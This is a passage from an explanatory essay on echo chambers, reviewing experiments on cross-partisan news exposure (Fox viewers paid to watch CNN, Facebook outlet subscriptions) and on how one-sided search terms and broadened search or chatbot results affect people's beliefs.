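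This is some of the best evidence on whether people in an echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, can learn from outsiders. Most participants had an unfavourable view of CNN, and Trump had spent years telling them not to believe it. They never came to like the channel, but they did learn from it, and they became less confident that Fox would report anything bad about Trump. People can evidently learn some things from a source they distrust, at least if they are willing to watch it for money.

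Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that two months later the viewers had almost completely returned to their earlier habits and opinions. Joshua Kalla is more cautious. He told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data are inconclusive, although many of the effects appear to have gone.

The experiment also bears on whether exposure to the other side backfires. Nearly all of its participants were Republicans, like the people who reacted against Bail and colleagues' bot, but they moved towards the views of a channel they disliked after watching it for hours a week. *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-month experiment in Türkiye that also got people to use more of the other side's news and found some moderation.

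Piccardi and colleagues describe the results of field experiments like these as mixed. That is fair if each experiment counts equally, but Levy's sample was more than ten times as large as Bail and colleagues', and he found no shift in opinions in either direction. His result and the experiments on single messages suggest that backfire is uncommon. It may still happen when the messages come from the other party's politicians, as many of the bot's did. A platform that wanted to show people more of the other side would therefore do better to start with news reports than with politicians' messages.

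### Search terms and search results

A search engine can narrow what people read even if it gives everyone the same results for the same query, because people with different beliefs search for different things. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this effect with 9,906 participants. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her might search for "caffeine health risks" and get a list of risks, because the search engine is designed to return the most relevant pages.

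The bias in what people type is fairly mild. When 768 people wrote search terms on six subjects, a research assistant judged 9% to 34% of the terms to be one-sided, depending on the subject. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their search terms was between 0.13 and 0.24. But a one-sided search can noticeably affect what people choose. The researchers had Dutch students search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

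Leung and Urminsky first tried to get users to correct for this themselves. Asking people to do a second search didn't help, but that test was weak because it had only 130 participants. In a larger study, they assigned 431 people to search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. Some first had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite search term. Afterward, the benefits and risks groups differed in how healthy they thought caffeine was by 1.67 points without this prompt and 0.87 points with it.

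The researchers stress that the prompt didn't eliminate the gap, but it nearly halved it, which is a large reduction for a single question. The 1984 experiments would lead us to expect this effect, since the prompt is a version of considering the opposite.

The researchers then built a search engine and a chatbot and varied only the results. Participants used one or the other and typed whatever they liked. Some received the usual results for what they typed, while others, without knowing it, received a broader selection.

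| Tool and subject | People | Average belief, usual results | Average belief, broader results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine: caffeine and health | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Search engine: age and thinking ability | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| AI chatbot: age and thinking ability | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of caffeine or of how thinking ability changes with age. The chatbot used ChatGPT to answer each person's question in about 250 words or fewer. The researchers instructed it to give the most relevant and accurate answer to half of the participants and to cover several perspectives for the other half. In all three studies, people rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as the usual ones.

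An earlier study suggests that a chatbot needs this kind of instruction. Answers from GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced, usually included the opposing view. Even so, people who read its answer to "nuclear energy is good" finished with more favourable views of nuclear energy than people who read its answer to "nuclear energy is bad". Microsoft's AI version of Bing only sometimes turned such one-sided queries into neutral ones before searching.

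Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than prompting the user, but their studies don't really establish this because they measured the two remedies differently. The prompt narrowed the gap between two groups who had searched for opposite things. Changing the algorithm to return broader results raised a whole group's average, which doesn't show that people who started out disagreeing ended up any closer.

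Another of their studies tested that more directly. It asked 751 people for their views on caffeine and had some search in their own words and others search for both benefits and risks. On average, people who started one point apart finished 0.64 points apart if they used their own words and 0.55 points apart if they did the balanced search. Balanced results narrowed the gap further, but most of the original disagreement remained even when everyone had searched for the same thing.

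### Who agrees to change, and for how long

The people who accept such offers are unlikely to be typical. Levy's advertisements reached 978,628 Facebook users, and 37,494 of them completed the first survey. If he had offered opposing outlets to everyone who completed it and 48% had accepted, they would have made up fewer than 2% of those who saw the advertisements. Most of the others ignored the survey and never learned of the offer, so a platform that put the same buttons in people's feeds might persuade a larger share to accept.

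The Fox experiment's sample was even more selective. Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla's warning that their results may not apply to people who wouldn't watch another network for money. Viewers who turn down $15 an hour to watch CNN presumably distrust it more than those who accept. The Brazilian field experiment, in which the most hostile partisans avoided talking to the other side, is consistent with this.

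Researchers can overcome reluctance by withholding information from people. Bail and colleagues didn't tell participants what the bot would post, and Leung and Urminsky didn't tell theirs that the search results had changed. This is acceptable in a short study with ethical oversight, but a company that secretly did the same to all its users would be deciding for them what they ought to read. It could instead offer the broader results openly. In a small survey by Leung and Urminsky, 84% of respondents said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but they may not all use it, since more people say they want a chronological feed than seem to use one.

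Paying people to change what they watch is expensive. At $15 an hour, 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks costs about $350 a person, so paying a million Fox viewers would cost about $350 million, and most of the effect might be gone by the new year. Levy's subscriptions cost nothing beyond finding the participants. A Fox viewer also has to choose CNN again every evening, and has no reason to once the payments stop. Someone who subscribes to an outlet on Facebook keeps receiving its posts until she cancels or the algorithm stops showing them, so a single decision was still affecting what Levy's participants saw two months later.

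Habit is especially strong in television. According to Aguiar (2022), in *United Facts of America*, the researcher David Rothschild found that people stay in partisan television audiences month after month but tend to drift in and out of echo chambers online. He thinks one reason is that a television stays on the channel where the viewer left it.

### What people get from their own side

People also have good reasons to go back to partisan channels. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that many viewers come to these channels for things other than politics and form a habit of watching, even if they don't fully share the channel's slant. A viewer might like a presenter's jokes or the company of a familiar voice. A senior producer at MSNBC once told a colleague that its viewers "come to us for comfort", according to the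 Columbia Journalism Review. Persuading such viewers that the other channel is more accurate wouldn't give them what they watch for.

Relying on a trusted source also saves effort, and listening to people who have been right before is sensible. Mosleh and colleagues' experiment with bots suggested that who people are can matter more than what they post. Suppose the reader belongs to an online tenants' group whose members once helped her recover a deposit. She might happily follow a landlord too. If a scheme required her to follow him instead of the group, she would get a more balanced view of rents but lose friends and free legal advice.

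People have to change less when an attempt adds to their sources than when it takes something away. Levy's participants kept all their usual sources, while the Fox viewers had to be paid to give up some of their evenings of Fox.

### Are preferences fixed?

The overall news diet of Levy's participants moved toward whatever outlets he had happened to offer them, so their preferences alone did not determine what they read. If they had, participants would have turned down or ignored the opposing outlets, or made up for the new posts by visiting more of their usual sites elsewhere. They did prefer their own side, but only slightly (59% against 48%) compared with Twitter users who were followed by strangers. People may be more selective about whom they connect with than about which news they read. Levy had also encouraged his participants to subscribe, whereas the strangers on Twitter gave no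 such encouragement.

In the search experiments where researchers asked people why they had chosen their search terms, only between 5% and 11% said they were trying to confirm what they already believed. Some may not have admitted it, but people also rated the broader results as no less useful. Much of the one-sidedness in these searches seems to come from how people phrase a question, and a search engine can correct for that without overriding what they want.

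Neither study shows that anyone's tastes changed. Levy, like Leung and Urminsky, changed what was easily available, and people used what was there. The Fox viewers could have watched CNN all along, and they went back to Fox. To keep party loyalty out of the search studies, the researchers avoided partisan subjects and asked about age and thinking ability without mentioning Joe Biden, whose age was then a campaign issue. They expect broader results to have less effect where people hold strong political views, and Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* reports that they are now extending the work to more politically charged subjects. Leung told the outlet that they also need to find out when broader results would expose people to more false information, since the other side of a question is sometimes wrong.
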